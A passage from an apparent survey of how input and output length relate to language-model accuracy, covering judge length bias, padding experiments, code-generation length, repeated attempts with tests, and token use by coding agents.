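After the correction, the same GPT-4 model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the instructions. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. But users may also prefer long responses, so agreement with them does not prove that the correction removed the bias. The correction can also be unfair to a model whose responses are longer because they contain more useful information.

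Developers were still guarding against this bias in 2025. To train the reward model for R1's helpfulness, DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and selected 66,000 pairs of responses so that the preferred and rejected ones had comparable lengths across the dataset. The reward model also assessed only the final response, so a long chain of thought could not by itself raise the helpfulness score. Matching lengths across a dataset does not fully guard against the bias, because the longer response may still usually be preferred on some kinds of question and rejected on others.

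Even without a length bias, a judge's preference is a poor measure of accuracy. R1-Zero scored 24.7% on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval and the finished R1 scored 87.6%, but their scores on the 2024 AIME problems were close, at 77.9% and 79.8%.

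## Experiments on input length

Long prompts often contain hard tasks. A long mathematics problem may have more conditions to satisfy, and a long programming prompt may describe a more complicated program. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, researchers keep the question fixed and add text around it.

Accuracy can fall on longer inputs for three reasons. The model may not find the text it needs, similar text may distract it, or the length itself may lower accuracy even when the model has found the right text and there is no similar text to distract it. Experiments use different designs to test for each cause.

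| Design | Cause it tests |
|---|---|
| Ask the model to copy out the relevant text | Failure to find the text |
| Add a few misleading sentences, leaving the total length almost unchanged | Distraction |
| Add meaningless padding, or copies of the relevant text | Length itself |

The most common design hides the relevant text in ordinary unrelated prose, which mixes the causes.

### The same question in a longer prompt

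In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) wrote true-or-false questions that each required two facts. For example, one paragraph places Ethan in John's living room, another describes the room's marble floor, and the question is whether Ethan is in a marble-floored room. They padded the prompts from about 250 tokens to as many as 3,000 and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and two Mistral models. Average accuracy fell from 92% to 68%, where guessing would give 50%.

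The padding was extracts from books, paragraphs from similar questions or copies of the two relevant paragraphs. Accuracy fell even with the copies, where the models did not have to find the relevant text or ignore anything irrelevant. Book extracts usually lowered accuracy more than similar paragraphs did, so distraction by similar text was probably not the main problem. Levy and colleagues also counted failures to answer as errors, and these were more common when the input was long.

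The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes a rerun of the test in which reasoning models (Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning models and OpenAI's o3-mini) were more robust to the longer prompts than GPT-4o and the ordinary Phi-4.

### Distraction by similar text

Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, tested 18 models for its report *Context Rot* (2025), including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. In one experiment, the researchers hid a sentence containing a college classmate's best writing advice in a long collection of essays or scientific papers, then asked the models for that advice. They also added sentences that almost answered the question, such as a professor's best advice or the classmate's worst. One such sentence lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Four sentences barely change the input's length, so the drop can be attributed to distraction.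 The added sentences also lowered accuracy more when the input was longer.

All 18 models were more accurate at finding a hidden sentence when the sentences around it were shuffled. Shuffling did not change the length of the text, so accuracy depends on the order of the surrounding sentences as well as on length.

Chroma also asked models 306 questions about past conversations, giving them either the full history of about 113,000 tokens or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. The difference was largest for the Claude models, largely because they often declined to answer when given the full history. Reasoning improved results at both lengths, but the models still did better with the short version. Because this comparison combines all three causes, it shows the benefit of perfectly selecting the relevant parts but not why the full history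 is harder.

Irrelevant text lowers accuracy more when an answer depends on several facts. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026), GPT-4.1's accuracy on questions that combine facts fell from 57.5% to 30.5% as the input grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens. On questions that a single passage answers, it fell from 63.5% to 57.0%.

### The cost of length itself

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested models' ability to find information separately from their ability to use it. They inserted up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the information and the question, and in a separate run asked the model to copy out both. With 30,000 tokens inserted, Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%.

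They then replaced the essays with blank spaces. In one example with 25,000 spaces, the model correctly calculated that x2 was 100, but then wrote that x2 + 46 could not be calculated because x2 was unknown.

In the strictest version, the researchers masked the padding so that the model could not attend to it. The model could then attend only to the words of the short prompt, but their position numbers placed the information and the question up to 30,000 tokens apart. The table shows accuracy without padding and how many percentage points it changed with 30,000 tokens of padding. The researchers masked the padding for the two small open models and used visible spaces for the commercial ones.

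| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, masked | Mistral-7B, masked | GPT-4o, spaces | Gemini 2.0, spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 97.0% (−50.0) | 66.0% (−34.0) | 100% (0) | 100% (0) |
| GSM8K | 86.1% (−19.6) | 64.5% (−15.1) | 87.8% (−7.0) | 83.2% (+6.2) |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 62.8% (−21.1) | 53.8% (−11.8) | 82.4% (−1.0) | 81.9% (−3.9) |
| HumanEval, programming | 57.3% (−50.0) | 34.8% (−7.9) | 68.3% (−3.1) | 86.0% (−1.8) |

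There is therefore good evidence that input length itself lowers accuracy in the two small models, while any loss in the commercial models is much smaller. Du and colleagues also tested a Claude model, but its reported figures for variable sums and HumanEval are identical, which suggests a copying error.

Masking may exaggerate the accuracy lost to longer input. Llama lost 50.0 points on HumanEval with masked padding but only 19.4 with visible spaces, even though only the spaces could distract it. Training rarely if ever includes such masked gaps, so some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar input.

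Du and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by having the model copy out the relevant text and then answer from the copy in a new, short prompt. This raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7% when the original prompt was padded with 26,250 tokens of essays, and from 70.6% to 76.2% without padding.

### How much of the effect remains in 2026

Meaningless padding hardly changes the average accuracy of the best recent models. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. Reasoning was off or at the lowest setting each model allowed. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark. Across eight models, the largest drop was 5.9 points (DeepSeek-V4-Pro on factual questions) and the largest gain was 8.5 points (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on graduate-level science).

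Individual answers were less stable than average accuracy. On one multiple-choice benchmark, GPT-5.4's average fell by 2.1 points, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 26.2 points, after a correction for chance. Gains on other questions offset only part of these losses. Length is only part of the reason, since even 10 tokens of made-up words changed some answers. Switching from no reasoning to low reasoning effort made GPT-5.4's answers much more stable.

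Experiments that remove irrelevant text give similar results. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) asked models about simple facts scattered through passages from books, with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. He cut the inputs to a quarter of their length, either by removing only irrelevant text or by removing the middle of the prompt, whatever it contained.

| Model | Full input | A quarter, with all needed facts | A quarter, with the middle removed |
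|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 27.9% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 42.9% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5% | 73.3% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 95.0% | 30.8% |

Only the two weaker models gained significantly from losing the irrelevant text. All four did much worse when the cut removed facts they needed.

Finding one passage among many similar ones is still hard for models when the input is extremely long. In the MRCR test, a conversation contains several identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* (AI Insight Log) cites Anthropic's results for inputs of a million tokens, in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3%, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%.

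Task difficulty often matters more than input length. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did well with 128,000 tokens of input, but their performance fell sharply when the tasks became harder. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) reports that models did worse when a prompt contained more items to process, but that more than doubling the input with filler made little difference. Length had a separate effect in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026). On the simplest logic problems, accuracy was 99.1% when the median input length was 133 tokens and 85.5% when it was 2,604.

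#### Long inputs that shorten the reasoning

Padding can also lower accuracy by making a model reason less. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put a long passage of Shakespeare before 400 olympiad mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy alone | With Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens alone | With Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
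| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |

The models whose reasoning shrank by the largest share also lost the most accuracy. This may help explain why Zhang and colleagues found so little average harm, since their models reasoned little or not at all. On graduate-level science questions, gpt-oss-120b at its lowest effort setting lost 2.1 points in Zhang and colleagues' test. In Rodionov and colleagues' test, it lost 20.7 points as its reasoning fell from 10,762 tokens to 3,711. The two studies used different padding, so the comparison is only suggestive.

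The models mostly cut the checking that follows a first answer. On easier problems, the part of Qwen3-32B's reasoning before the first candidate answer shrank by 12.4%, and the part after it shrank by 36.1%.

Restoring the reasoning recovers some of the accuracy. When Rodionov and colleagues told Gemma to check everything again, its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the Shakespeare text still in the prompt and to 71.8% with the text removed. They also trained a small Olmo model to keep reasoning at its normal length despite the padding. Padding lowered that model's accuracy by 2.3 points after the training, compared with 3.1 points before. Shorter reasoning therefore seems to account for only part of the loss in that model.

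### Long prompts in programming

*BioCoder* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of bioinformatics functions, provided an early sign that long prompts might hurt code generation. For models that averaged at least 2%, pass@k was lower with longer prompts. For the GPT models and SantaCoder, a small open model, scores dropped sharply after about 500 tokens.

These plots are weak evidence that prompt length itself lowers accuracy. A function that depends on a lot of other code needs a longer prompt and is probably harder to write. Also, some of the models could accept only 2,048 tokens, while the Python prompts averaged about 2,800, so the researchers had to cut some prompts short.

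Comparing different prompts for the same functions is more informative. This table gives pass@1 on the Python functions.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 24.7% | 13.2% |
| Description and the code the function needs | 28.8% | 38.4% |
| Description and all the surrounding code | 22.8% | 10.7% |

Adding the necessary code nearly tripled GPT-4's success rate, but adding everything else as well removed the whole gain. However, people helped select the necessary code by hand, which a programmer cannot always do before the function exists.

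Later results on larger bodies of code are also mixed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes LongCodeU, a 2025 test on which nine models got substantially worse at understanding code longer than 32,000 tokens, although they accept at least 128,000. *RepoReasoner* (2026) tested whether models could predict the output of code from a software project, given 10,000 or 30,000 tokens of code retrieved from it. The longer input raised Qwen-2.5-14B's pass@1 from 36.0% to 40.3% but lowered that of the version specialised for code from 40.4% to 37.8%. DeepSeek-R1's score also fell slightly.

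Retrieving more code makes the input more likely to include what the model needs, but also adds more code it doesn't need. This tradeoff could make accuracy peak at an intermediate input length, as it did in *MHRC-Bench* (2026), a test of completing hardware designs. One fine-tuned model produced the exact completion for 24.4% of the Verilog examples with 512 tokens of input, 37.8% with 2,048 and 30.1% with 8,192.

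Added input helps most when it supplies information the model cannot infer. The worked examples of short drafts in Xu and colleagues' experiment did this, as did the feedback on answers in McFadyen and colleagues' tests. In programming, specifications and test results can do the same by showing what the program should do, which the model would otherwise have to guess.

### When output becomes input

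An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, so its input grows as it writes. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), where agents build a whole software project from a description, the average task took 180 turns and accumulated about 90,000 tokens of history, in addition to the 18,800-token description.

An earlier exchange can change how much a model writes. Rodionov and colleagues asked science questions after an unrelated question in the same conversation. All five models reasoned for less than half as long as when given the science question alone, and accuracy fell by 0.9 to 8.4 points. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest cut in reasoning, 74%, and the smallest loss of accuracy.

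When an agent fails after a long history, the length may not be the cause, because harder tasks also take more steps. *ProgramDistill* (2026) compared runs by nine models on tasks requiring different numbers of dependent repairs. Success fell as the number of repairs rose, even among runs with similar input lengths. Among runs on the same task, longer inputs were weakly correlated with better scores (+0.11). Some of the extra input, such as source files and test results, may have been useful. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), models that retrieved more text through their tools also tended to be more accurate.

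Shortening the history can therefore remove information the agent still needs. OpenAI notes that repeated summaries can omit why a fix failed or how a component behaves. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes and search its earlier history, so it can recover a requirement or test result without rereading everything at each step.

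## Length and accuracy in code generation

One wrong line can make a program fail every test, and a longer program has more lines that could be wrong. Longer programs do fail more often, but they also tend to come from harder tasks. Mistakes matter less in the reasoning that a model writes before the program, because the model can correct them before it writes the code.

### Longer programs

*Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation* (Tian and Zhang, 2025) compared correct and incorrect programs written by older open coding models, such as Code Llama and DeepSeek-Coder, none of which had reasoning training. The problems came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems labeled by difficulty. Its developers keep adding new problems that models are unlikely to have seen in training.

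| Difficulty | Average length, programs that passed | Average length, programs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 294 | 418 |
| Medium | 475 | 664 |
| Hard | 400 | 784 |

Wrong programs were on average about 40% longer than right ones on easy and medium problems and nearly twice as long on hard ones. The paper doesn't give the unit of length.

Grouping problems into three difficulty levels removes only part of the confounding. The programs that passed were shorter on hard problems than on medium ones, which suggests that the models mainly solved the hard problems that have short solutions. The averages also pool models of very different ability. The weakest solved 1.1% of LiveCodeBench and the strongest 11.9%, so the correct programs came mostly from the stronger models, while the incorrect ones came from all models. If the weaker models also wrote longer programs, that alone would produce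 a gap in length between correct and incorrect programs.

Tian and Zhang's own explanation is that the models lose track of the prompt. As the models wrote more code, a shrinking share of their attention went to the prompt and a growing share to the code they had just written. To counteract this, the researchers calculated the model's scores for each possible next token twice, once normally and once with part of the prompt masked, and combined them:

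adjusted score = ω × (score with the full prompt) + (1 − ω) × (score with part of it masked)

When ω is greater than 1, the masked part of the prompt has more influence than usual. On HumanEval, a set of 164 problems written by Chen, Tworek and colleagues, this raised pass@1 by 3.7 to 12.9 points in six models.

Some of that gain probably came from trying again. The researchers made the adjustment only when the model's first program had failed a test, so the model got a second attempt only at problems it had failed. When they made the adjustment without using tests, the average gain on HumanEval was 4.7 points instead of about 7.4. The gain was larger for long prompts (11.7 points) than for short ones (1.1 points). The models evidently could make better use of their prompts, but this does not establish that long programs fail because of fading attention.

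Newer models show a similar pattern. In *CodegenBench*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to write fast versions of 106 standard linear algebra routines. The models were most reliable when the code was under about 50 lines, and pass@1 fell sharply for longer code. The paper describes this length both as the length of the generated code and as the length the task required, so the result may mean only that tasks needing long programs are harder.

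Other results from the same benchmark suggest that accuracy depends on the difficulty of the routine. Pass@1 fell as the routines moved from vector to matrix operations. On ordinary processors, it was about 8 points lower for routines with complex numbers than for those with real numbers. On a less common chip, some models called processor instructions that do not exist, so the programs failed to compile regardless of length.

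In *VerilogMonkey*, Niu, Du and colleagues (2025) measured the length of a human-written reference solution for each of about 200 problems in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. They had six models write up to 512 programs per problem. When the reference solution was shorter than 64 tokens, the models usually succeeded with one program. Between 64 and 1,024 tokens, single programs failed more often, and generating more of them helped most. Above 1,024 tokens, even 512 attempts helped little.

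Niu and colleagues use reference length as an indicator of a problem's difficulty, and their results show where repeated attempts are worth making. Because reference length is fixed for each problem, whatever the model writes, the results cannot show whether a model that writes a longer program for the same problem is more likely to be wrong.

### Writing on after the program is finished

Some programs are long because the model kept writing after the useful part ended, which Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2024) call excess generation in *When to Stop?*. They had five coding models write functions in four programming languages, and three experienced programmers marked where the useful part of each of the 2,000 outputs ended. Depending on the model and language, between 59% and 100% of outputs continued past that point. The models added functions that nobody had asked for, code to test the function,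 or the same comment repeatedly.

The excess output was often longer than the program. In Python, the smallest Code Llama model needed 51 tokens on average but always kept generating until the 300-token cap stopped it. Guo and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from their training data, since a typical code file contains many functions. A version of Code Llama with further training on programming problems and solutions overran in 59% of Python outputs, compared with 97% for the model it was based on.

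To stop the models in time, the researchers trained a small classifier that uses a model's internal state at each token to predict whether the useful part of the output has ended. Generation stops at the end of any line where most of the predictions favour stopping.

| Model, Python problems | Tokens before | Tokens after | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 299 | 64 | 41.2% | 41.0% |
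| Code Llama 34B | 265 | 64 | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| StarCoder 15.5B | 204 | 74 | 42.6% | 42.6% |

Here an intervention cut output by up to 79% with almost no effect on accuracy, as expected if the removed tokens came after a finished program. Tian and Zhang also tested Code Llama, so excess text may have lengthened some of the programs in their comparison.

### Reasoning before the program

On programming problems, as in mathematics, reasoning models tend to write more when they are wrong. Wang and colleagues found this by comparing repeated answers to the same LiveCodeBench question. They counted both the reasoning and the program in each answer's length. A bad start, such as an unworkable algorithm, could explain the pattern here too.

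Comparisons between models, however, link longer output to higher accuracy. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) estimated how its models would rank among human competitors on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training, reached a rating of 808, better than 11% of competitors. The reasoning model o1 reached 1,673 (89%), and an early version of o3 reached 2,724 (99.8%).

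These models differ in training as well as in how much they write, so the ratings do not isolate the effect of length. The paper's description of how o3 used its extra tokens is more informative. When a solution was hard to check, the model often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both on small inputs and compared the results. Such checks can reveal an error that rereading the code would miss.

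Raising the token limit gives more direct evidence. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), Samadi, Ficek and colleagues tested four open models on the problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. They generated 5,000 programs for each part of a problem and recorded the best score. Three models kept improving up to the highest limit they supported, which was 120,000 tokens for OpenAI's two gpt-oss models and 64,000 for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-235B levelled off after about 48,000. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did better than the gpt-oss models at low limits and worse at high ones, so their ranking depends on the limit.

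#### A training curve

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, tracked output length and accuracy on 456 hard contest problems while training a 36-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. As training went on, the model wrote more, and its accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its average output length. As with R1-Zero, this trend does not show how much of the gain came from the extra tokens.

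Two changes to the training raised accuracy without relying on longer outputs. The first was to train the model to judge whether a given program was correct, and then train it to write programs. This raised accuracy from about 33% to 38% at an average of about 70,000 tokens per problem.

The second change concerned the length limit. Normally a right answer of 89,999 tokens earned the full reward and one of 90,001 earned nothing. Zhang and colleagues replaced this with a gradual decline,

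reward for a right answer of L tokens = (90,000 − L)/30,000, for L between 60,000 and 90,000

with the full reward below that range and none above it. A right answer of 75,000 tokens therefore earned half. Wrong answers earned nothing at any length, so the rule gave the model no reason to give up early on hard problems. Accuracy was then higher for the same number of tokens.

Training on longer single outputs also came to require too much computation. When outputs averaged about 100,000 tokens, one training step took four hours on 256 processors, because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the length. The researchers therefore switched to several shorter outputs per problem.

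### Many attempts and a test

Repeated attempts suit programming because a computer can run each program. A majority vote over the programs' text is useless because two correct programs rarely match word for word, but tests can identify a working program even if every other attempt fails.

Suppose a 32,000-token attempt solves a problem 50% of the time and a 4,000-token attempt solves it 20% of the time. Eight short attempts use as many tokens as one long one. If the short attempts are independent and the tests are perfect, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@8) is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, compared with 50% for the long attempt.

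This advantage shrinks if the 20% is an average over problems of unequal difficulty. If the model solves half of the problems 40% of the time and never solves the other half, pass@8 is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁸), or 49%, slightly worse than the long attempt.

It also shrinks if some wrong programs pass the tests. Suppose all right programs and 10% of wrong ones pass, and the user takes the first program that passes. Each attempt then has a 20% chance of producing a right program that passes and an 8% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. The first program to pass is right 20/28 of the time, or 71%, and more attempts cannot raise the success rate above that.

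| Short attempts | Total tokens | Equal problems, perfect tests | Half the problems impossible | Equal problems, imperfect tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 8,000 | 36% | 32% | 34% |
| 4 | 16,000 | 59% | 44% | 52% |
| 8 | 32,000 | 83% | 49% | 66% |
| 16 | 64,000 | 97% | 50% | 71% |

Niu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any program passed the benchmark's own tests, so their results are closest to the case with perfect tests. On one Verilog benchmark, GPT-4o solved 64.1% of problems when it generated one program per problem and 87.2% when it generated 512. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini solved 81.4% with one program and 89.1% with ten. GPT-4o, the older model, therefore came close to o3-mini's results with ten programs, but it needed many more attempts. Generating 500 programs with GPT-4o cost about $1.87 per problem.

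#### When the real tests are hidden

Programming contests keep their scoring tests secret and limit the number of programs a competitor may submit. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 IOI, where it generated 10,000 programs per problem and could submit 50. Submitting 50 at random would have scored 156 points on average, and OpenAI's selection method scored 213. Submitting all 10,000 would have scored 362, just above the gold medal threshold, because the model had written many more winning programs than the method could identify.

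Even a few example tests help a good deal. On Codeforces, rejecting programs that failed the examples provided with each problem raised the same model's rating from 1,807 to 2,092. The full selection method, which also used a learned scoring function and tests written by the model, added another 122 points.

Samadi and colleagues developed a method called GenCluster for the same 50-submission limit. The model writes test inputs, and the software runs every candidate program on them and groups programs with identical outputs. The model then compares programs from different groups in pairs, and GenCluster submits programs from the groups that win most often. With this method, gpt-oss-120b scored 332 when it generated 50 programs per part of a problem and 447 when it generated 5,000, which was enough for a gold medal.

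The method combined long reasoning with a large number of attempts. Generating 5,000 programs for each of the contest's 39 parts took about 7.3 billion tokens, or roughly 37,000 per program, and the comparisons took another 7.3 billion or so.

#### Choosing the program with the longest reasoning

Samadi and colleagues also tested whether reasoning length helps in choosing which of the 5,000 programs to submit.

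| Method of choosing | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning overall | 277 |
| Random | 300 |
| GenCluster, with a random program representing each group | 406 |
| GenCluster, with the longest-reasoned program representing each group | 447 |

Picking the programs with the longest reasoning was worse than picking at random when programs weren't grouped, but better within groups. The researchers take the second result as a sign that longer reasoning goes with correctness within a group. But programs in the same group behave identically on all the test inputs, so most are probably right or wrong together. Picking the longest-reasoned program may instead have helped because the model that compared the groups rated it more favorably.

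OpenAI had used length in a simpler way with o3. For each problem in the 2024 IOI, it generated 1,024 programs and submitted the 50 that had taken the most test-time compute to generate, scoring 396. The paper does not compare this with submitting 50 chosen at random from the same model, so the high score may be due to o3's ability rather than the selection rule.

### Debugging as well as repeating

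A model can also use test results to fix its programs. In *S\**, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) combined separate attempts with debugging. Their system, also called S\*, generates 16 programs, runs each on the problem's example tests and gives the results to the model, which can revise the program up to twice. To choose among the finished programs, a model writes an input on which two of them are likely to differ, the system runs both on it, and the model judges which output is right.

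The table gives the share of 511 LiveCodeBench problems solved, in percent.

| Model | One program | One program, debugged | Majority vote among 16 | S\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.9 | 51.7 | 46.6 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 47.4 | 59.5 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 62.1 | 59.3 | 67.3 | 76.3 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 69.1 | 70.1 | 75.8 | 85.7 |
| o1-mini | 76.5 | 79.9 | 81.6 | 85.3 |

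Voting here compared the programs' outputs instead of their text. Debugging helped the two models without reasoning training more than voting did, while voting helped the three reasoning models more. However, GPT-4o mini debugged the reasoning models' programs, and a weaker model may well make a stronger one's program worse. That could be why QwQ's score fell.

With S\*, GPT-4o mini solved 3.7 percentage points more of the problems than o1-preview, a reasoning model, did in a single attempt. The comparison does not control for the number of tokens used. S\* can write up to 48 versions of a program per problem, and choosing among them takes more computation.

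Much of the benefit is available without S\*'s elaborate selection step. In a separate test with four models and eight programs per problem, choosing at random among the programs that passed the example tests gave an average accuracy of 53.8%, compared with 57.5% for S\*'s method. Adding tests written by a model seems to have helped a little, since the figures Li and colleagues give for the four models average 55.3%, although they report the average as 53.1% and say the added tests did not help.

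#### The same number of tokens

*Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared three ways for Claude Sonnet 4 to use the same token budget on 15 hard coding tasks: reasoning, writing separate programs, or revising one program in response to feedback. When the model wrote separate programs, the task counted as solved if any of them passed.

| Budget (tokens) | Reasoning only | Separate programs | Revising after feedback |
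|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| 5,000 | 73.3% | 77.8% | 93.3% |

With 1,000 tokens, writing separate programs worked best, probably because there was little room left for revision. With 5,000, revising did better than even a perfect choice among separate programs. With 20,000, revising solved all 15 tasks in two of three runs, while the best result for reasoning alone was 86.7%. Each task counts for 6.7 percentage points, so the lead at 5,000 tokens is only two or three tasks, but it suggests that information from outside the model can help more than further reasoning.

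#### Checking without running the code

Zhang and colleagues replaced the tests with the model's own judgment. Their system works on a problem in 16 parallel threads. In each thread, the model writes a program and checks it several times by reasoning about it. If any check finds a fault, the model revises the program, for up to 16 rounds. The system submits the program with the most favourable checks. If there is a tie, it chooses the program from the earlier round, because a mistaken criticism can lead the model to break a working program.

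This depends on the model judging accurately whether a program is correct. Before the special training, about 78% of the programs it judged correct were in fact correct. Afterwards, about 89% were.

With one submission per problem, the full system matched the underlying model's pass@16, which assumes a perfect checker. It also solved more of the 456 problems than GPT-5 at high effort. But to make up for the missing checker, it used an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem, roughly seven times the 1.1 million that sixteen single attempts of about 70,000 tokens each would use.

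## Tokens spent and tasks solved by coding agents

The relationship between token use and success in coding agents depends on which runs one compares. For a given agent, failed runs are longer than successful ones, but on a given task, the agents that succeed usually take more steps than those that fail. When the same agent attempts the same task several times, accuracy rises from the run with the fewest tokens to the next and then levels off.

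Most of this evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the agent receives a project's code and a real report of a problem with it, then edits the code to fix the problem. An agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks on which its change passes the benchmark's tests.

### Why agents read far more than they write

In each round, the model generates some text and a tool call, such as a command to open a file, edit it or run a test. The scaffold adds the result to the history and sends the whole history back to the model, which keeps no record of earlier rounds. If an agent opens a file in round 3 of 40, the model therefore processes that file's contents in each of the remaining 37 rounds.

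If the first prompt has P tokens and each round adds a tokens to the history, the total input over n rounds is

total input = nP + a × n(n − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of rounds. The table uses invented values. The first prompt has 5,000 tokens, and each round adds 1,500 tokens, of which the model writes 300.

| Rounds | Total input | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 117,500 | 3,000 |
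| 20 | 385,000 | 6,000 |
| 40 | 1,370,000 | 12,000 |
| 80 | 5,140,000 | 24,000 |

Doubling the rounds from 40 to 80 doubles the output but multiplies the input by almost four. Real agents also read far more tokens than they generate. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports 36.3 billion input tokens and 192.7 million output tokens in its tests of very long programming tasks, so the models generated only about 0.5% of the total. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens on a repository task as models used on a single-round question about code.

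Developers charge less for input that their systems have recently processed and stored. At the GPT-5 prices that Bai and colleagues list, a million tokens cost $0.125 as stored input, $1.25 as new input and $10 as output. In the 40-round example, the stored input would cost about $0.16, the new input $0.08 and the output $0.12. Stored input can be the largest expense even at a steep discount, as Bai and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

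An agent's token total mostly reflects how many rounds it took and how much text it loaded, so it is a poor measure of how long the agent reasoned. Some studies count steps instead, which avoids counting the same text repeatedly but counts a one-line command the same as a long piece of reasoning.

### The same agent on different tasks

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared the successful and failed trajectories of three agents on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, another selection of similar tasks. It counted every thought, action and result as a separate step.

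| Agent and benchmark | Mean steps, successes | Mean steps, failures | Failures longer by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Lite | 158 | 178 | 12.6% |
| SWE-agent, Verified | 152 | 180 | 18.5% |
| OpenHands, Lite | 61 | 80 | 31.0% |
| Prometheus, Verified | 147 | 221 | 50.7% |
| Prometheus, Lite | 87 | 136 | 56.6% |
| OpenHands, Verified | 54 | 99 | 82.5% |

Majgaonkar and colleagues suggest that stopping long runs early could save computation. However, successful and failed runs overlap considerably in length, which the averages don't show. SWE-agent's longest successful run on Lite took 537 steps, while its longest failure took 351. A limit low enough to stop many failures would also have stopped some successes.

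Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same pattern in 19 agents, built from 14 models and eight scaffolds. Every agent took more steps when it failed, with increases ranging from 14.0% to 111.9%. Each also took more steps on tasks that few of the other agents solved, so task difficulty could explain both the longer trajectories and the failures.

Human ratings of difficulty would not be enough to correct for this, because tasks with the same rating can apparently be very different for an agent. Professional developers estimated how long each SWE-bench Verified task would take a person, and Bai and colleagues compared those estimates with the tokens agents used. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.32. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

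Some tasks that look easy are also too hard for every agent, however many steps it takes. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 tasks that none of the 19 agents solved, although each needed changes to at most ten lines of one file. The developers had estimated that each would take an hour or less. In one case, a plotting library doubled an image's resolution every time it saved and reloaded a figure. The correct fix was three lines in the code that saves the figure. The best agent found the right file, but spent 61 steps trying to prevent the doubling elsewhere and edited four other files. In 10 of the 12 cases, the best agent similarly misjudged where the fix belonged or how much it should cover.

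### Different agents on the same task

To remove the effect of task difficulty, Mehtiyev and Assunção compared agents on the 416 tasks that some solved and others did not. For each task, they averaged the number of steps taken by the agents that succeeded and by those that failed. The successful agents took 44.0 steps on average and the unsuccessful ones took 39.6. The successful agents averaged more steps on 263 of the 416 tasks, or 63%.

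This is a real case of the reversal in the invented example of easy and hard questions. But comparing different agents adds a confounder, because stronger agents may take more steps.

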